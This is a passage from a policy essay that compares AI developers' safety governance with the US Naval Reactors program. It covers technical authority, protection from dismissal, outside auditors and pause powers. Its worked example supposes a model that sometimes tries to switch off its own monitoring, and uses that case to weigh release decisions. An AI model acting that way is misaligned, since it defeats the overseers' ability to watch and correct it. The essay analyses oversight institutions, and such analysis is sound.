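The Director of Naval Reactors also chooses the officers who will run the reactors. A developer can be equally strict about who may start a training run or change a model's monitoring. It can't interview everyone who uses its models, though it could limit the most dangerous abilities to customers it has checked. Choosing operators this way therefore does more to prevent accidents inside the company than misuse outside it.

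Pay is simple but expensive to change. Employees of AI developers often own shares, which become more valuable if the company's models succeed. A company could pay its safety reviewers entirely in cash and remove release dates from their performance targets. It would probably have to offer them high salaries to make up for the lost shares.

An organization can remove bonuses and still be under pressure to work quickly. Kroll and colleagues note that before USS Scorpion sank, the Navy had cut safety-critical work from the submarine's overhaul to return it to service faster. That pressure came from the Cold War rather than from pay.

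### What needs an outside party

A company can set itself some requirements that are strict but achievable. It could forbid any training run without working monitoring, or require that staff be able to shut down a released model within 15 minutes, and engineers can check compliance with both rules. A rule that a model must never deceive anyone would be stricter, but nobody knows how to meet it, and managers would soon sign waivers, as NASA managers did for the space shuttle.

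Competition can weaken even good rules. Hastings-Woodhouse found that Anthropic's safety policy at the time allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. This is understandable for a company with rivals, but it is in effect a waiver written in advance. If all developers had to follow the same rule, they would have much less reason to include such a waiver.

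According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Trump administration was already regularly preventing some AI model releases in August 2026, on criteria it had not specified. Naval Reactors also withholds approval, but shipyards can read its requirements before they start work. AI developers would likewise need to see the government's criteria in advance to design models that meet them.

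*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) comes closest to proposing resident representatives. It calls for outsiders to examine a developer's systems and safety claims, using deep and secure access to confidential information. METR's researchers at Anthropic already have much of that access, but they lack the Navy representatives' power to stop unsafe work.

One compromise would be to let outside evaluators order a short pause. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something similar for technical staff on a government project. Anyone who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run through one designated person, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that somebody might use this to sabotage the work, which is a reason to keep the first pause short. For a private developer, getting a manager to look at the evidence would be worth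 losing an hour.

### What needs law

AI developers already have a single accountable head, in a sense, in their chief executive. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares a chief executive's power to release a model with the President's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and finds the concentration of power dangerous in both cases. Rickover also wanted one person to be responsible, but that person had to understand the technology in detail. A chief executive also has to raise money and beat competitors, so an AI developer would need a technical head below the chief executive, with final authority over technical safety.

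The company can create or abolish that post in an afternoon. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) explains why leaders seldom give up such power. Commanders have good reason to support safeguards against hackers, because these protect their own control. They often resist safeguards against bad orders, and those safeguards usually need their agreement. Torges is writing about armed forces, but a chief executive has much the same reason to resist.

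An eight-year term fits AI badly. Someone finishing such a term now would have started in December 2018, two months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that struggled to write a coherent story. Much of what that person knew at the start would be out of date. The technical head of an AI developer also doesn't need to stay as long to face the results of their decisions, because the results of a model release often appear within months. They still need protection from dismissal, but a term of three or four years might be enough.

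Dual appointment is the hardest feature for a company to create, because everyone inside it ultimately answers to the same board. Giving the technical head two bosses in different departments wouldn't help if both wanted to release a model. The second boss must have something different at stake, as the Secretary of Energy does when the Navy wants a ship at sea. A state or federal office that would share the blame for a disaster could fill that role, but only if a law or binding agreement gave it a say in appointing and removing the technical head.

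### One refusal under four arrangements

Suppose a developer has a rule that it won't release any model that tries to switch off its own monitoring in more than 1 in 10,000 tasks. Its last model met the rule. In 20,000 test tasks, the new one tries four times, or once in every 5,000 tasks. Retraining would take six weeks, and a rival plans to release its own model on Tuesday. The chief executive wants to release the new model anyway, with a filter to block such attempts. The filter stops all four attempts, but engineers built it by studying those four, so this is weak evidence that it would stop a fifth. On Friday the technical head refuses the release.

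The chief executive's argument is reasonable, because even if the model's true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a test of this size would produce four or more attempts about 14 percent of the time. A test of 100,000 tasks would probably settle the question, but it could not be finished by Tuesday. Much therefore depends on who has to prove their case, and at Naval Reactors that is the person who wants to go ahead.

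Under integrated authority, the technical head also runs the program and must approve every model release, so withholding approval stops the release. If the technical head has no protection from dismissal, the chief executive can appoint a replacement who approves the filter, and the model can be released the next day.

If dismissing the technical head requires a state official's consent, the chief executive has to explain the four attempts to someone who gains nothing from the release. The longer test may finish before the official agrees. The technical head's refusal will probably hold, unless the chief executive can get around it by moving releases to another department. To prevent this, an agreement would have to fix the technical head's duties as well as the term, as the executive order does for the Director of Naval Reactors.

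The same protection can make a bad decision worse. A technical head responsible for the deadline might accept the filter. An engineer could write a dissent, but it would go to the same person, whom the chief executive could no longer easily remove.

When technical authority is separate, a program manager is responsible for the deadline, so the technical head has less reason to accept the filter. But in most companies the chief executive would settle a dispute between the two, and could overrule and then dismiss a technical head who had no protection.

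Even if the technical head is protected from dismissal, the chief executive can still decide the appeal and release the model. The refusal can hold only if the appeal goes to someone who wants the release less than the chief executive does, such as an independent committee of directors. Protection still helps in that case, because a technical head who fears dismissal may never appeal.

Separate authority with protection and an independent appeal is the best of these arrangements for this refusal. It can still fail if the technical head never hears about the four attempts. The program ran the tests, so a manager who expected trouble could report only an average across many tests. The manager could also call the new model a minor update that needs no approval. To avoid the ignorance that hampered NASA with Starliner, the technical head would need someone present when the program runs its tests.

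None of these arrangements stops the rival from releasing its model on Tuesday. A developer can probably withstand losing one launch, but if it keeps losing them, its directors may relax the rule.

### Whether it takes a government project

A single government project would have no domestic rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should create one, but argues that such a project could set one list of conditions for pausing without the risk that a less careful company would get ahead. Congress could give a board of technical experts the power to approve or forbid large training runs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for a national project. It calls for controls like those in the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the resulting AI unchecked.

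Such a project could have public funding, one customer and a legal charter, as Naval Reactors does. But *America's Superintelligence Project* insists on speed because of competition from China, so some of the pressure to hurry would remain. Secrecy could also make dissent harder. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, secrecy suppressed atomic scientists' objections during the Manhattan Project.

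Naval Reactors also didn't need to take over its suppliers. A similar office could hold technical authority over private AI developers, though the government would not be their only customer. One model RAND outlines for AI security, a program that authorizes developers for federal use, would give the government some of a buyer's leverage, but a developer with enough private customers could decline to take part.

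AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and differs too fundamentally from nuclear technology for policy to rest on the comparison. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite view and treats nuclear energy as the most direct parallel. It also warns that formal compliance can hide known problems, as it did in Japan before Fukushima.

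Much of this dispute is about weapons, treaties and international inspectors, which have little to do with whether a company should record dissent or report near misses. Hatz adds that a comparison can be useful even if it only shows what won't work. But the critics' point about general-purpose technology does apply to Naval Reactors. The office writes requirements for a machine whose main job is to make steam, run by a crew the office has trained. An AI developer's requirements have to cover a product that may both write software and give medical advice, for people the company has never met.
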